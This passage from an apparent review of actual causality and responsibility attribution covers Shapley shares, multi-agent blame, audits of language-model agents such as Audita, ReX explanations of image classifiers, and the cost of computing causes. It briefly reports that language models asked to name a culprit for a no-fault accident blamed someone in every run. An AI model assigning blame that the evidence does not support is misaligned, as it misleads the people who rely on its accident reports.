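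In three card games, the method almost always beat random search and brute force. But when too little about the context could be inferred from a run, the approximation could be poor even with unlimited computing power. The method also returned to the Chockler–Halpern degree, which counts an agent's own actions in the contingency, so the assassin could again lower his score by planning a second attempt.

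### Shares that add up to one

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) had already objected that the degree of responsibility ignores how many causes an agent takes part in. They model the situation as a game that specifies what each player knows at each move. A coalition is responsible for an outcome if its members could together have ensured that it did not happen and no smaller group of them could have.

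In their example, three players want two coins to match. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, one coin is tossed, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side of the other coin.

No player can guarantee a match alone, but two pairs can. Players 1 and 3 can do it if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the toss. Players 2 and 3 can do it in either mode, because they can coordinate in mode A and player 3 can copy the toss in mode B. The smallest responsible coalition that includes any given player has two members, so all three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both coalitions and the others to only one each.

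Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value instead. Imagine the players joining a group one at a time, and give the credit to whoever makes the group able to guarantee a match:

| Order of joining | Who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Player 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Player 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Player 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Player 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Player 2 |

Player 3 makes the difference in four of the six orders and gets 2/3 of the responsibility, while the others get 1/6 each. These shares describe the players' power before the game begins. If player 1 then chooses mode B and player 3 sees the toss but picks the other side, player 3 gets all of the responsibility, because he knew how to avoid the mismatch.

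Shares that add up to 1 are useful for dividing a bill for damages, but they don't show how close each agent was to being decisive, which is what Chockler and Halpern wanted to measure. If a motion passes with 7 votes in favor, each winning voter gets a Shapley share of 1/7 whether 6 people voted against it or none did, whereas the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Baier and colleagues intended their values only for comparing players within a single game.

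They also dispute the verdict that Suzy alone broke the bottle. That verdict depends on holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, which is not a decision anyone made. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who fire at the same moment, when only physics determines whose bullet arrives first. Most people would condemn both assassins. Halpern's degree of blame can also assign blame to both, provided neither was sure that the other's bullet would arrive first. The disagreement is partly about whether one number should cover both causing a death and trying to cause one.

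In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Halpern and Meir Friedenberg extended Halpern's work with Kleiman-Weiner to groups. They assigned a degree of blameworthiness to the group, given beliefs about what its possible actions would lead to, and then divided it among the members, also using the Shapley value.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that dividing blame by the Shapley value may put more of it on those who contribute more to a task, which can seem unfair in a collaboration. The Shapley value measures a member's effect on the bad outcome, not the amount of work done, so the objection applies mainly where members who do more work also have more effect on that outcome, as when the most active member has the most chances to make a mistake.

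Qi and colleagues prefer to judge an AI system by what it should have known. In their setting, the system decides a case itself when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. If the system decides wrongly without consulting the person, Qi and colleagues hold both the system and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. They therefore don't require that a different action would have changed the outcome.

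*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) keeps the Shapley value but applies it to probabilities. In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If the first vehicle had braked, it would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6.

To value a group, Mu and Najib keep its members' actual behaviour fixed and suppose that everyone else does their best to prevent the crash. With both vehicles in the group, a crash is certain. With only the first in the group, the second brakes and the probability is 0.6. With only the second, it is 0.2. With neither, both brake and the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The Shapley values are then:

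- First vehicle: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second vehicle: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The total is 0.88, which leaves out the 0.12 probability of a crash that neither could have prevented.

Mu and Najib also compute stable combinations of strategies for agents that weigh their expected responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey. These agents would have a reason to exploit any responsibility formula that lets them lower their score without behaving better.

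### Language-model agents

By 2026, researchers were applying these ideas to agents built from language models, whose failures can involve dozens of steps. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration. For each step in a failed run by a single agent, the method tries up to three corrections, rerunning or predicting what follows each one. The step scores 1 if any correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

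The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. However, it tests causation by applying the but-for test to one step at a time, with no contingency. If two errors are each enough to spoil the result and correcting one leaves the other in place, both score 0. This matters more for deciding who was responsible than for repairing a run, which was Bonagiri and colleagues' main purpose.

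*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured the problem in simulated payment systems where messages could arrive late or get lost. In 70 cases, either of two faults was enough to cause a loss, as with the two rocks that hit at once. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of these cases, while searching for the smallest set of faults to repair together identified the pair as the cause in all 70.

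Sharma also tested a method that could change only the agent's actions. Its model had no variable for a lost message, so the method attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 cases where faulty messages were the cause. The agents in these tests were fixed programs, not language models.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use both the modified definition and the Chockler–Halpern degree. Their system audits groups of software agents, robots and human supervisors. Each message in its record names the earlier messages it acts on and the effect its sender intends. After an accident, the audit has four steps:

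1. Check whether each command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the outcome. Discard the commands that fail, such as one that a supervisor stopped in time.
2. Find the causes among the remaining commands and grade them. A required action that nobody took, such as an emergency halt, also counts as a possible cause.
3. Rerun the events without each proposed cause, and report it only if the outcome disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.
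4. Determine separately which participants breached a duty. A participant is culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome.

The first step largely replaces the contingencies in Halpern's definition. Du and Chen prove that in all their scenarios, nothing needs to be held fixed once the preempted commands are removed. The definition then reduces to a but-for test on sets of events and identifies the same causes as the NESS test. Removing preempted events first can change the degrees of responsibility. For example, discarding Billy's throw at the start would give Suzy a degree of 1 instead of 1/2.

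The finding on duties is necessary because causal grades alone can be misleading. Suppose two planning agents each propose the same unsafe plan, a dispatcher passes it on, and a robot carries it out, causing an accident. Either planner's proposal would have been enough, so each planner gets 1/2. The dispatcher and the robot each get 1, because the accident required both of them. The dispatcher and the robot therefore get higher grades than the planners who proposed the plan.

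Du and Chen tested the system on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. Three agents solved each problem, and another combined their answers. The error is the total difference between the degrees a method reports and the reference degrees, so lower is better:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
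| Changing one step at a time, as in CausalFlow | 0.408 |
| Audita, causal grades alone | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, deployable version | 0.159 |

The deployable version does not see the correct answers. It does slightly better because the version that sees them can find a breach whenever an answer is wrong, even if the agent followed all its duties.

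The comparison is biased towards Audita because the reference degrees are themselves Chockler–Halpern degrees adjusted for breaches of duty. Causal grades without that adjustment did no better than changing one step at a time, and the Shapley value did better than both. With the smallest language model tested, the Shapley value also did better than the full system, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111.

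The choice of definition matters less in a test on simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models asked to name a culprit did so in every run, even though the instructions allowed the answer "NONE". Audita assigned no blame in any of the 300 cases.

Audita's advantage depends on rerunning events. On 184 recorded failures that Du and Chen could not rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models given the same records.

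Du and Chen based their simulated accident scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents was overdetermined, so they took overdetermination from the literature on law and causation. The records are too few to show that overdetermined accidents are rare, but they give no evidence that investigators often need more than a but-for test.

The choice of duties mattered much more. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same but applied a different standard of duty, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. An operator that writes the duties for its own system could therefore decide many of the findings on culpability in advance.

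## Explaining classifier outputs, and the cost of computing causes

Audits such as Du and Chen's treat each message or command as a single event. People affected by an AI system often want more detail than this, such as which part of a scan made a classifier report a tumour, or which entry on a form led to a loan refusal.

Chockler, who defined the degree of responsibility with Halpern, later applied it to images. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, an open-source tool that finds a small set of pixels sufficient for a classifier to give the same label as it gave the full image. ReX only sends images to the classifier and reads the labels, so it also works on proprietary systems whose internals are secret.

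### How ReX works

ReX treats the classifier as a causal model with one variable for each pixel and one for the output. A pixel's variable is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if ReX has replaced it with a fixed masking value. The output is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label. An explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the label when ReX masks everything else, and that would lose it if the set were any smaller. ReX looks for one as follows:

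1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask different combinations of rectangles and ask the classifier to label each result. With four rectangles there are 14 combinations to test.
3. Find the smallest set of rectangles that includes a given rectangle, keeps the label and contains nothing superfluous. The rectangle's score is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in that set.
4. Split the high-scoring rectangles into four again and repeat. Stop when they contain fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same score.
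5. Start again from a different random split, 20 times by default, and average the scores for each pixel.
6. Mask the whole image, then reveal pixels from the highest score downwards until the original label returns.

*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the scoring. If one part is enough by itself to produce the label, its pixels score 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, the pixels in each score 1/5. With the usual split into four parts, the lowest score above 0 is 1/4. A part with no influence scores 0, and ReX ignores it from then on.

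Suppose the classifier needs both the top left and the bottom left of a picture to recognize a bus. Each scores 1/2. ReX can't mask one while it examines the other, because the label would disappear, so it keeps the bottom left visible while splitting the top left, and then does the reverse. It repeats the process with random splits because a single split may not show where to look. If the bus is exactly in the centre, for example, all four rectangles may be equally necessary.

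The score is the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility, in the form that goes with the modified definition, applied to the masked image. Masking the whole image removes the label, and a cause of that loss is a minimal set of masked pixels that would restore the label if ReX revealed them. Chockler and colleagues prove that such a cause is the same thing as an explanation, assuming that the classifier gives the fully masked image a different label. Halpern's theory also has a separate definition of explanation, which covers a range of contexts. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) report a 2024 proof by Chockler and Halpern that ReX's kind of explanation is equivalent to that definition too, under ReX's simplifying assumptions.

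The most important assumption is that pixels do not affect one another. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but covering one leaves the others unchanged. The Halpern–Pearl test therefore does not need to hold anything fixed and reduces to a but-for test on sets of pixels, much as it did in Audita once the preempted commands were gone. Chockler and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for classifiers that are said to learn causes as well as correlations.

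ReX's answer is also approximate. The pixels it returns are always sufficient, because it checks them with the classifier, but a few may be unnecessary.

### Comparison with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers and four image collections. Three of the collections were standard (ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD). The researchers made the fourth, "Photobombing", by covering parts of ImageNet pictures without changing the classifier's label.

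The other tools rank pixels but do not pick out a sufficient set, so the researchers applied ReX's final step to every tool's ranking. The average sizes of the resulting sets on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image, include:

| Tool | How it ranks pixels | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Approximate responsibility | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Reads the network's internal layers | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
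| LIME | Fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the image | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | Averages over random masks | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX found the smallest sets of pixels in all 12 pairings of classifier and image collection. On the Photobombing images, at most 4.5 per cent of the pixels it selected fell on the added patches, compared with at least 8 per cent for every other tool.

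Results on the other measures were less one-sided. The insertion test reveals pixels in rank order and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. ReX had the best score in 7 of the 12 pairings, but LIME beat it on all four collections with the ViT classifier. On VOC2012, between 55 and 64 per cent of ReX's pixels lay inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects, and no other tool exceeded 36 per cent. On ECSSD, which also has outlines, LIME did better than ReX with every classifier.

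ReX did worse than several other tools on the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and gives better scores when the classifier's confidence falls quickly. Chockler and colleagues argue that this test penalizes a tool for finding more than one explanation. In one picture of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels, each enough for the label, so the classifier's confidence stayed high until most of them were removed. The argument is reasonable, but judging explanations by size favors ReX, which was built to find small sufficient sets.

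ReX took about six seconds per image. Grad-CAM took about four, most of it spent on extracting the sufficient set.

### Detectors, scans and model comparisons

Object detectors label many things in one picture, and explaining each separately is slow. A 2023 version by Kelly, Chockler and colleagues masks parts of all the detected objects at once. For ten objects found by YOLO, a widely used detector, it needed 271 queries, compared with 2,071 for ReX. It stops at the first sufficient combination it finds to save time, which can produce odd results, such as giving a person's foot as the explanation for detecting that person.

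Kelly, Chanchal and Blake used ReX to compare 15 classifiers from five families on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered 5 to 8 per cent of the image for the ConvNext and EVA families, and 23 to 25 per cent for Inception. The classifiers also relied on different parts of the image. Among the best models from each family, the highest average overlap between any two models' sets was about 0.3, where 1 means identical sets.

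Sufficient sets were 2.6 percentage points larger when the classifier was wrong, after allowing for differences in accuracy between models. Kelly and colleagues suggest that an unusually large set could be a reason to recheck a classification, though they accept that such a small difference may have limited practical use.

In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) adapted the tool to three-dimensional brain scans. They tried it on a classifier that distinguished stroke patients from healthy people with 97 per cent accuracy. Splitting a scan in half along all three axes would give eight blocks and up to 256 combinations to test, so they split it along two axes chosen at random, which gives four blocks.

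ReX is less useful when a classifier reports that a scan is healthy, because there is no tumour for it to locate. A doctor might instead ask what would have made the classifier report one. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, answer this by altering the scan:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labelled as diseased.
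2. Take the pixel values from ReX's explanation of that label.
3. Choose a small area of the healthy scan and move its pixels step by step towards those values, querying the classifier each time.
4. If the label does not change, try a larger area.

Other methods train a second neural network to draw the altered image, which makes it hard to know whether a change reflects the classifier or the network that drew it. This method needs no second network. Its best version used explanations that were both sufficient and necessary, meaning that the label also disappears when ReX masks only the pixels in the explanation. This version changed the label for 85 per cent of 560 brain scans and 67 per cent of 277 pictures of skin lesions, while keeping the images close to the originals.

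It outperformed two image-generating methods when the altered image had to stay close to the original. When larger changes were allowed, the generators succeeded more often on the skin pictures, sometimes by replacing the entire lesion. The altered images don't have to look like real disease, because their purpose is to show what the classifier responds to. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors find them useful.

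### Scores for feature values

A parallel line of work explains the outputs of classifiers that take a list of features, such as income and age. It scores each feature value by the original Chockler–Halpern formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is now the smallest number of other feature values that must change before changing this one alters the output.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example with four features, each 0 or 1, where the input (1, 0, 0, 1) has the label 0. Changing the first value alone changes the label, so it scores 1. Changing the second alone does not change the label, and neither does changing the third and fourth together. Changing the second, third and fourth together does, so if no smaller set of changes works, the second value scores 1/3.

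Bertossi's score measures how easily the label could have been different, whereas ReX measures how little of the input is needed to keep it. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "bus", ReX gives each wheel a score of 1. Bertossi's formula gives each wheel 1/2, because the label changes only if both wheels are removed.

Bertossi shows that the score is closely related to fault diagnosis, a branch of AI dating from the 1980s. Suppose a circuit should output 1 but outputs 0. An engineer looks for a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, would make the output possible. Bertossi proves that a component is an actual cause of the malfunction exactly when it belongs to such a set, and that the rest of the set is a minimal contingency for it. To apply this to a classifier, one treats the label as the malfunction and the feature values as the components that may be faulty. Algorithms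 developed for diagnosis can then help find causes, as Bertossi and Babak Salimi had already shown for database queries.

The modeller still decides which features may change. If they declare one fixed, it can no longer be part of a contingency, and the scores of the others may fall.

Looking only at inputs and outputs can also give the wrong answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have changed the decision, but changing both would. Bertossi's formula would therefore assign each a responsibility of 1/2, even though the bank never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues report that SHAP, the family of Shapley-value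 tools that includes KernelSHAP, also splits responsibility roughly evenly.

A model of the bank's procedure gives a better answer. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose she were a man, she would have gotten the loan, so her gender is the cause and her credit is not. The equations have the same form as those in the braking model in which only the driver is to blame, but here the bank's rule justifies the direct arrow from gender to rejection.

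### The cost of finding causes

Holding facts fixed takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible contingencies doubles with each variable added to the model. Computer scientists describe such difficulty with complexity classes. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly.

Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. One run of the model can confirm that the event is a cause if the right contingency is known, but finding that contingency may require trying a great many. For a combination of events, one must also show that no smaller part of the combination would be enough. Halpern proved in 2015 that this makes the problem DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that ask whether the answer to one NP question is yes and the answer to another is no.

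Causes are harder to compute under the earlier versions of the definition. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that deciding whether something is a cause under the 2001 version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, though it is only NP-complete when every variable is either true or false. Gadi Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Alexander Ivrii later showed that the same problem under the 2005 version is complete for D₂ᵖ, the counterpart of DP at that higher level. Much of the extra computation comes from the second check that these versions need.

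ReX's problem is easier because pixels do not affect one another, but it is still intractable. Checking whether a given set of pixels is an exact explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample can be checked quickly, but confirming a correct explanation may take a long time. ReX avoids this by computing approximate explanations, with a number of queries that grows linearly with the number of pixels.

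To compute causes in other systems with existing software, Amjad Ibrahim and colleagues first translated the definition into logical formulas for a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. In 2020 Ibrahim and Pretschner recast the definition as an optimization problem to find the smallest cause. These methods give exact answers, but Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles point out in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) that they work only when every variable is true or false and the investigator knows all the equations.

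Reyd and colleagues gave up guaranteed accuracy to remove these restrictions. Their basic algorithm changes one variable at a time and checks whether the outcome disappears. It keeps the most promising attempts, adds another changed or frozen variable to each, and repeats. It needs only a system or simulator on which to try interventions, and it can handle variables with many values and systems that behave randomly. However, for each new problem, someone must write a rule that estimates which attempts are promising.

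A second algorithm uses the causal graph to look for causes, first among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then among the variables that affect those, and so on backwards. Reyd and colleagues proved that this finds exactly the right causes if each step searches exhaustively. They tested it on Ibrahim and Pretschner's model of attackers trying to steal a master key, in which an attacker who succeeds preempts those who come later. With ten attackers and more than 100 variables, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds.

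The second algorithm's accuracy depends on the graph it is given. In tests on 300 small random models, unnecessary arrows only slowed the search. But when the researchers removed up to one arrow into each variable, the algorithm found the correct set of causes in only 40 per cent of the models. An investigator who is unsure whether one variable affects another is therefore safer including the arrow.

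Urbaniak and colleagues use random sampling instead. For an event to be a cause under Halpern's definition, some contingency must reveal that the outcome depended on it. Urbaniak and colleagues score the event by how often randomly chosen contingencies reveal this dependence, and the investigator can choose how much computation to use. Under certain conditions, the exact score is above 0 only for actual causes. But sampling may miss a dependence that only a few contingencies reveal, and the method needs a full probabilistic model of how the system works.

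### Masked images and missing people

Masking causes problems that faster computation doesn't solve. In their comparison of 15 classifiers, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that almost every image ReX creates is unlike the classifier's training data. A classifier that recognizes a peacock from 5 per cent of a picture may have learned which features matter, or it may give confident answers on too little evidence. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the smallest sufficient sets of pixels may be a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned its training data too closely. They also note that a classifier's confidence in the label can be very low when it is given only the sufficient pixels.

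The masking value can also change the explanation. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues masked brain scans with 0, the explanations largely overlapped with the damage from the stroke. When they used patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations highlighted a different part of the brain. Using the average brightness of patients' scans gave no interpretable result. The researchers suggest that the healthy patches may reveal other regions the classifier relies on, but they have not yet tested this on a large set of scans. Until someone does, doctors have no firm basis for preferring one explanation to the other.

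A correct explanation of a label does not settle who should be held accountable for the decision that followed. Suppose a classifier misses a stroke and a hospital sends the patient home. ReX's model has variables for the pixels and the label but none for the company that trained the classifier, the hospital that bought it or the doctor who accepted its label, so none of them can be a cause in that model.

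Ibrahim and colleagues' *Actual Causality Canvas*, an interactive platform for investigating accidents and explaining AI systems, allows a wider model. Users first build a causal model, then use logs, recordings or witnesses to establish what happened, and finally ask whether a particular event was a cause. For questions of liability, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend asking about causes that involve people, and counting a failure to do an expected job as a possible cause. In the hospital's case, an investigator could ask whether the patient went home because the doctor did not examine the scan.
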